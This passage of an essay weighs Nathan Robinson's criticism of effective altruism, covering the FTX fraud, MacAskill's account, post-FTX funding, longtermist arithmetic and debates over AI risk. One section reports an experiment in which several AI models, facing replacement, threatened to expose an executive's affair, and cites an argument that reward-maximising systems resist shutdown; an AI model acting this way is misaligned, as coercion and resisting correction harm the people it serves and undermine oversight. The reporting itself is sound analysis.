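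Some people in the movement saw a danger. In November 2021, a third commenter had put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year. The commenter lowered that to 5% in March 2022, when forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a default at 1.3%. Even this commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not theft.

### Did anyone know about the fraud?

None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 say they warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019. A former Alameda employee argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known firsthand how it would treat deposits.

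Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Zach Robinson, 2023) reported that, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Zach Robinson worked for the charity and is not the editor of Current Affairs. The charity did not publish the details. Halperin (2023) confirmed the finding and added that three insiders who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Their testimony is probably the best evidence in the leaders' favour, since cooperating witnesses can expect lighter sentences for implicating others.

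The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, found no improper conduct by the trustees either. But two of them, both of whom resigned, had connections with the FTX Foundation, and it was not always clear which body they were acting for. The charity also had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest.

Even critics within the movement accept that its leaders didn't know about the fraud. The forum post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* calls for a much fuller inquiry, but its writer thinks it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader knew of the fraud or should have anticipated it. The case against the leaders is that they showed bad judgement under temptation. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, an article in the New Yorker, makes this case well, arguing that they couldn't have known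 that FTX would collapse but had "every incentive to ignore warnings". In less than nine months of 2022 the Future Fund gave away more than $160 million, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

Defenders can add that EA bodies had no say in running FTX. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, where he dealt with grants and hiring, and he writes that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. The charities could not have stopped the theft. This defence is weaker for Alameda, which a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism co-founded with EA donors' money. A charity also doesn't need authority over a company to turn down its donations or stop praising its founder.

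### MacAskill's explanation

In a Twitter thread in November 2022, MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage at Sam" and of hating himself for falling for the deception. He said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had abandoned the movement's principles. MacAskill cited passages by himself, Ord and Karnofsky to show that those principles ruled out such misuse. He also wrote that he had considered worries about the misuse of EA ideas speculative, and that he had probably been wrong. He then said little about FTX in public for more than a year, on the advice of lawyers.

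When he did speak, in the spring of 2024, he told the podcaster Sam Harris that hubris was mainly to blame. He rejected both the theory that Bankman-Fried had used effective altruism as cover from the start and the theory that Bankman-Fried had made a calculated bet and lost. On Clearer Thinking he argued that the fraud was such a terrible bet, even by utilitarian standards, that it can't have been carefully planned. He relied on the book *Why They Do It*, in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argues that white-collar criminals often act without much thought and don't see what they are doing as fraud.

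The argument from the terrible result is weak, because people miscalculate, and Bankman-Fried was unusually confident and fond of risk. MacAskill also has an obvious interest in an explanation that doesn't blame the ideas he has spent his career promoting. Soltes's work supports that explanation better. MacAskill doesn't clear the ideas completely, though. He worries that doing good may have made Bankman-Fried feel entitled to do wrong, and that Bankman-Fried had learned to pay too little attention to the downside of a bet. He agrees with Faux, against Robinson, that Bankman-Fried believed in the cause. He is sure of this because otherwise it was "the most wild long con ever".

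Robinson opens his essay by complaining that effective altruists adopt "being better than other people" as an identity. MacAskill comes closer to him here when he warns against "EA exceptionalism", one of the lessons he draws from FTX. He writes that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that people in the movement are about as likely to commit crimes as anyone else from similar backgrounds.

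### The money after FTX

In 2022 Robinson noted that donors had committed some $46 billion to EA causes and that most of it seemed to be pledges from "the same few billionaires". This was fair, since Bankman-Fried alone accounted for nearly half the total if it included all of the $22.5 billion Robinson credited to him.

After the crash, Robinson added a note suggesting that it might be a major blow to future funding. This is his only forecast that can be checked, and in the short run he was right. MacAskill had understood that Bankman-Fried planned to increase his giving to many billions, and all of that vanished. Dozens of projects could not use money they had received or expected. Effective Ventures paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also put Wytham Abbey, its 15th-century manor near Oxford and presumably Robinson's "castle",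 up for sale. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* notes, however, that the £17 million grant that paid for the manor was unconnected to FTX.

The loss made the movement more dependent on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A commenter on MacAskill's post wrote that Effective Ventures had "exactly one systematically important donor", meaning Open Philanthropy.

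On 19 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had used an earlier valuation to estimate the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, which was already nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

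Effective altruists will not get all of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister and co-founder Daniela have distanced themselves from the movement. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the value of a pledge of shares depends on the share price on the day. But Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, reports that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism and that philanthropies are already courting them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, thinks the listing has enriched many effective altruists, some of them "hiding in plain sight". Singer was more cheerful, telling Pollard that it was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to do something about extreme poverty.

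Robinson wrote that the crash might be a major blow to the movement, and it was one for a few years, though the movement will probably not stay poor. His complaint about dependence looks stronger now than in 2022, because the largest promise of money comes from seven people whose fortunes are tied to the shares of one company in a volatile industry. But nobody has accused them of stealing the money, and if many employees give as well, more people will decide where it goes than when Bankman-Fried was the donor. One problem with depending on the rich, even if their money buys bed nets, is that people who rely on a donor find it hard to believe bad reports about him, as MacAskill and his colleagues did with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill writes that having "good people" in charge of a company does not make up for weak oversight, and that he thinks of this particularly when considering how AI companies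 will behave.

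## Longtermism and AI risk in his criticism

Robinson also objects to how the movement wants to spend its money. He disagrees with longtermists when they rank preventing human extinction above relieving present suffering, though in *Defective Altruism* he has no objection to caring about people who aren't born yet. MacAskill had told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that future people matter, that there may be a lot of them and that we should try to make their lives better. Robinson thought these ideas important but not new. Philosophers have discussed "intergenerational justice" for decades, he writes, and socialists who talk of building a better world are obviously thinking of the people who will live in it.

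### From counting people to ranking causes

Torres explained how longtermists reach that conclusion in the May 2023 conversation in Current Affairs. Twenty years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, our local cluster of galaxies, a figure Torres gives as 10³⁸. A later estimate of 10⁵⁸ includes digital people living in simulations on planet-sized computers. By comparison, about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today.

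Suppose one project would lift all 1.3 billion people out of poverty, and another would reduce the chance of extinction by some tiny amount *p*. If there could be 10³⁸ future lives, and each counts for as much as one person lifted out of poverty, the second project is worth *p* × 10³⁸. It is worth more than the first whenever *p* is larger than 1.3 × 10⁹ ÷ 10³⁸, or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹, a change in risk too small for anyone ever to measure. The size of the future therefore determines the ranking before anyone has looked at the projects. Robinson quotes MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves as writing that we can often ignore all of an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers".

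The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on three large assumptions: that creating a happy person is as good as helping one who already exists, that we should maximise the total, and that we know which actions today will change the odds. Torres attacks the third, pointing out how badly people in the 1950s predicted 2023. Robinson mostly attacks the first two. He writes that it matters more to him that the humans who do exist have good lives than that humanity keeps existing forever.

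Most people probably share this view, but Robinson admits that MacAskill has a reply, which is that having a duty to help existing people but none to create more leads to a logical paradox. Robinson doesn't try to solve the paradox and instead refers readers to a hostile review of MacAskill's book. MacAskill's approach has its own problem, the "repugnant conclusion" that a colossal population with lives barely worth living is better than a small one living in bliss. Philosophers haven't settled whether creating people is valuable, so neither longtermists nor Robinson can assume the answer.

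His criticism is stronger when it relies on conclusions that longtermists have drawn themselves. 80,000 Hours wrote that even 13 degrees of warming would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that climate change therefore didn't affect what our first priority should be. Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund, argued in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and so do more to shape the far future. Torres acknowledges that many longtermists give money to relieve poverty anyway, which is to their credit, but in doing so they act better than their theory recommends.

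### What he added in 2023

In 2022 Robinson compared a species bent on filling the universe to a cancer. Talking to Torres after FTX collapsed, he extended the comparison to maximising anything, which he called "cancer logic", and said, "Don't maximize; get the right amount!" This is a slogan more than an argument, since a utilitarian will answer that the right amount of well-being is as much as possible. The criticism does apply to Bankman-Fried's willingness to keep betting the Earth at 51/49 odds, though Robinson didn't mention it.

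He also repeated and expanded a suggestion from one of the essay's footnotes, that we should solve the pressing problems first and that somebody can become a longtermist and look at the remote ones in a few generations, once those are solved. This is sensible for space settlement, where little is lost by waiting a century, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to work on the remote problems. Robinson doesn't apply it to climate change either. He wants action on that now, partly because the damage will be a "terrible inheritance" for the next few generations.

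Robinson could be right to reject longtermism and put people who already exist first, yet still be wrong about AI, because extinction would kill those people too. Torres distinguishes two reasons why a nuclear war that killed everyone would be bad: eight billion people would die horribly, and all the people who might have lived later never would. Robinson rejects only the second. If something has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive this century, that is 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. MacAskill made much the same point in 2024, arguing that the danger from AI may be near, so worrying about it need not rest on longtermism.

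### Is superintelligence possible?

Robinson wrote in 2022 that he found it hard to present the case for AI risk fairly, because he thought it "so unpersuasive and stupid". He still summarized it fairly enough, as the argument that machines may become as intelligent as humans, then improve themselves until they can outwit us, and that if we have programmed them badly we won't be able to stop them.

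His arguments about AI deserved a reply on the merits, but members of the movement's online forum didn't give him much of one. One post, *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine*, calls his dismissal of the risk "unhelpful but not surprising" and doubts that it did any harm, since the magazine's readers and the people working on AI safety hardly overlap. In the thread *Defective altruism by Nathan J Robinson in Current Affairs*, a reader who considered the essay one of the most thorough outside assessments of effective altruism asked for specific rebuttals, and somebody replied that the essay was the usual complaint about utilitarianism.

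Robinson's main objection to warnings about AI risk is that nobody had shown superintelligence to be possible. Physicists who warned about the atomic bomb could explain how to build one, whereas people warning about AI could only describe what a superintelligent machine might do if it existed. Robinson also found a flaw in an argument by Karnofsky, who had asked readers to imagine replacing every neuron in a brain with a digital one and concluded that the digital mind would be no different from the organic one. As Robinson says, this assumes that a machine can do everything a neuron does, which is the point in dispute.

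But engineers turned out not to need an account of how the brain works to build capable AI. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by writing full proofs for five of its six problems. In 2022 Robinson had written that being unintelligent was a core property of AI, and had compared the fear of very capable machines to a fear of pocket calculators.

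This doesn't make AI better than people at everything, and a machine that proves theorems needn't have harmful goals. But Robinson's confidence that capable machines were a matter for "prophecy or speculative fiction" has aged badly. His forecast was better than his argument. He suspected that we would see "within decades" programs that could write new Beatles songs indistinguishable from the real thing. He didn't say it would take decades, so the guess isn't wrong, but music software became very good within about a year and a half.

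### Made-up numbers and spooky stories

Robinson complains that people worried about AI use "made-up meaningless probabilities" in place of a theory. They say the chance of disaster may be only 2%, and ask whether you want to take it. He has a point, because nobody has observed other civilisations building AI, so the 2% can't be based on how often it destroyed them. Multiplying such a guess by 10³⁸ future people only makes it look scientific.

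People who refuse to put a number on AI risk still have to judge how likely it is. Someone who thinks society should spend nothing on it is acting as if the chance were about zero. Robinson was indignant at how low 80,000 Hours ranked nuclear war between great powers, though nobody has a measured frequency for that either.

Robinson then says that the scenarios are stories. He quotes Ord's argument that an intelligent system whose only aim is to maximise its reward will resist being switched off, resist changes to its goals and try to acquire resources, because it would otherwise get less reward. Robinson replies that this reads like "(very creative!) dystopian fiction". But he doesn't address the argument's disputable premise, that the system would have a single-minded preference for reward.

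Experiments since then give Ord's worry some support, though none has shown anything like a takeover. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models, from Anthropic and other companies, as email assistants in fictional firms. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. Telling them not to do such things made the behaviour rarer but did not end it.

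Sceptics can answer that the researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at that time. Robinson had said that we should look at what is actually happening instead of telling stories, and a staged experiment does not meet that standard. But some models did resist being replaced in tests, so Ord's argument now has some experimental support.

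The sceptical view persists. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Companies do have reasons to make their products sound powerful, but Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book Robinson was attacking, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Robinson later interviewed, saw some truth in the theory that talk of extinction is marketing. But he observed that Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken much less about the risks as he came closer to power and profit, which would be odd if he were using them to promote his products.

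### Does the fear distract from present harms?

Robinson wrote that, "worst of all", worrying about a killer AI distracts from the problems computers will cause anyway. He listed counterfeit images and videos, weapons, and lost jobs, including those of artists and designers.

He was right about many of these harms. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios may use it. In his interview with Robinson, Lovely granted that past forecasts of mass automation had mostly been wrong, but thought it would be a mistake to count on that indefinitely. Even if total employment holds up, individual designers can still lose work.

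AI fakes are also already in use. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. A political consultant had arranged the calls, and federal regulators later fined him $6 million.

The harms are real, but Robinson also needs to show that fear of extinction takes attention away from them, and he offers little evidence that it does. His best example is Karnofsky, who gave up working on charities for the poor to work on AI, while still thinking that helping the poor was one of the best things to do. That is a painful trade-off between AI and malaria, but a trade-off between different dangers from AI is much less obvious. Lovely worries about autonomous weapons, job losses and losing control of AI, and he wants companies to follow safety standards and pay for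 the damage their models do, which would help with several of these dangers.

The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, comes closer to Robinson's position. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the AI companies if they carry on as they are, and thinks these harms are entirely avoidable. But he blames these harms on the companies' pursuit of superintelligence. If he is right, people who worry about extinction and people who worry about hacking have reason to criticize the same companies.

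The last person Robinson cited in support of his view in 2022 was Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. Google had forced her out after she produced a paper on how its AI projects could reinforce social injustices. When Robinson told her that he doubted the danger of a "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster", she said he was correct and that "what they're selling is bullshit". She worried about predictive policing, remote killing and AI that makes oil companies more efficient.

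Gebru knows the field far better than Robinson does, but so do many people who disagree with her. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American labs, signed a statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The heads of labs have something to sell, and large numbers of experts can be wrong, so the signatures don't prove that the danger is real. But Robinson can't settle the matter by quoting one expert who agrees with him when many others disagree. Gebru's other charge, that effective altruists tell privileged people what they want to hear, could be true however dangerous AI is.

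### What the fraud can show

Bankman-Fried's theft of his customers' deposits has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, for example by escaping its restrictions. He also did not invent the concern. 80,000 Hours already had other reasons for putting AI at the top of its list, and the scientists signed the 2023 statement after his disgrace.

FTX is relevant to how the movement chose its priorities. Robinson told Torres that people who believe they have calculated the correct goals for humanity will see little need to ask anyone else, and he warned of "contempt for democracy". A small group chose the Future Fund's grants, using money from one man who shared their outlook. That group may have chosen well, but people outside it had no way to object. The same problem arises now that the movement hopes to get much of its money from Anthropic, which makes the kind of AI the movement worries about.

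The size of the numbers in longtermist arguments creates a further danger. If a reduction in risk of 1.3 × 10⁻²⁹ can outweigh the poverty of 1.3 billion people, it can also outweigh the loss of $8 billion of other people's savings. The trial did not establish that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, so FTX is at most an illustration of the danger. A person can also take AI risk seriously while counting only people who are alive now, which avoids this calculation.

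### Robinson's later writing on AI

Robinson's views on AI changed after 2022, though FTX doesn't seem to have been a factor. Two first-person essays, both apparently his, show the start of this change. In Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism* (2023), the writer describes experimenting with image generators, calls their power "astonishing" and says they "appear to be genuinely creative". Six months earlier, Robinson had called AI unintelligent. His politics had not changed. The essay ends by arguing that "the problem is not technology itself" and blames companies that will use AI to trick and exploit people more efficiently.

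*Will AI Enable New Musical Creativity or Undermine Musicians?* (Current Affairs, 2024) describes a 27-track album that Robinson made with the program Suno, though the only instrument he had ever played was the accordion, badly, in middle school. He was "shocked by the capabilities" of the software and had great fun with it. After making a radio jingle for his favourite coffee shop, he thought that people who write jingles would probably struggle, and he saw the question as who would get the money.

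Robinson sounded worried about AI by the time he interviewed Lovely for Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, probably in late 2024, judging by the news they discuss. He said he understood better than he had before ChatGPT why someone like Lovely paid so much attention to the dangers. (ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt.) He imagined a malicious person in a garage designing a virus with the help of the equivalent of a thousand scientists, and an army ordering humanoid robots to exterminate a village. He said even sceptics had to concede that the risks were enormous, and that the open question was whether they were "massive" or "colossal".

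He also said that there are "few downsides to taking safety seriously", because if the risks never materialise, that is a good outcome. This is nearly the same argument he mocked in 2022, but without the 2% figure. When Lovely said that an agreement between the United States and China might be utopian, Robinson disagreed and pointed out that Americans had managed to reach arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

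Robinson didn't take back the essay, though, or credit effective altruists for having worried earlier. Most of the dangers he described involve people using AI to do terrible things, or companies pushing the risks onto everyone else. Lovely explained the fear of losing control to a system more capable than humans, and compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a dam. Robinson replied that people in power needed to understand that they were dealing with something "quite real and dangerous", but didn't say whether he meant that loss of control.

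His magazine, Current Affairs, has also taken a harder line on AI. *Why We're Banning AI* commits it to remaining "handmade", in contrast to the album. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in September 2026, treats many kinds of catastrophic harm from AI as a clear risk, whether or not extinction follows, and asks why ruthless private companies have such power over the human future. This is the magazine's position and doesn't show that Robinson himself now fears extinction. But it contrasts with his 2022 warning in the magazine that young idealists shouldn't waste their lives on "an imaginary future death-robot".
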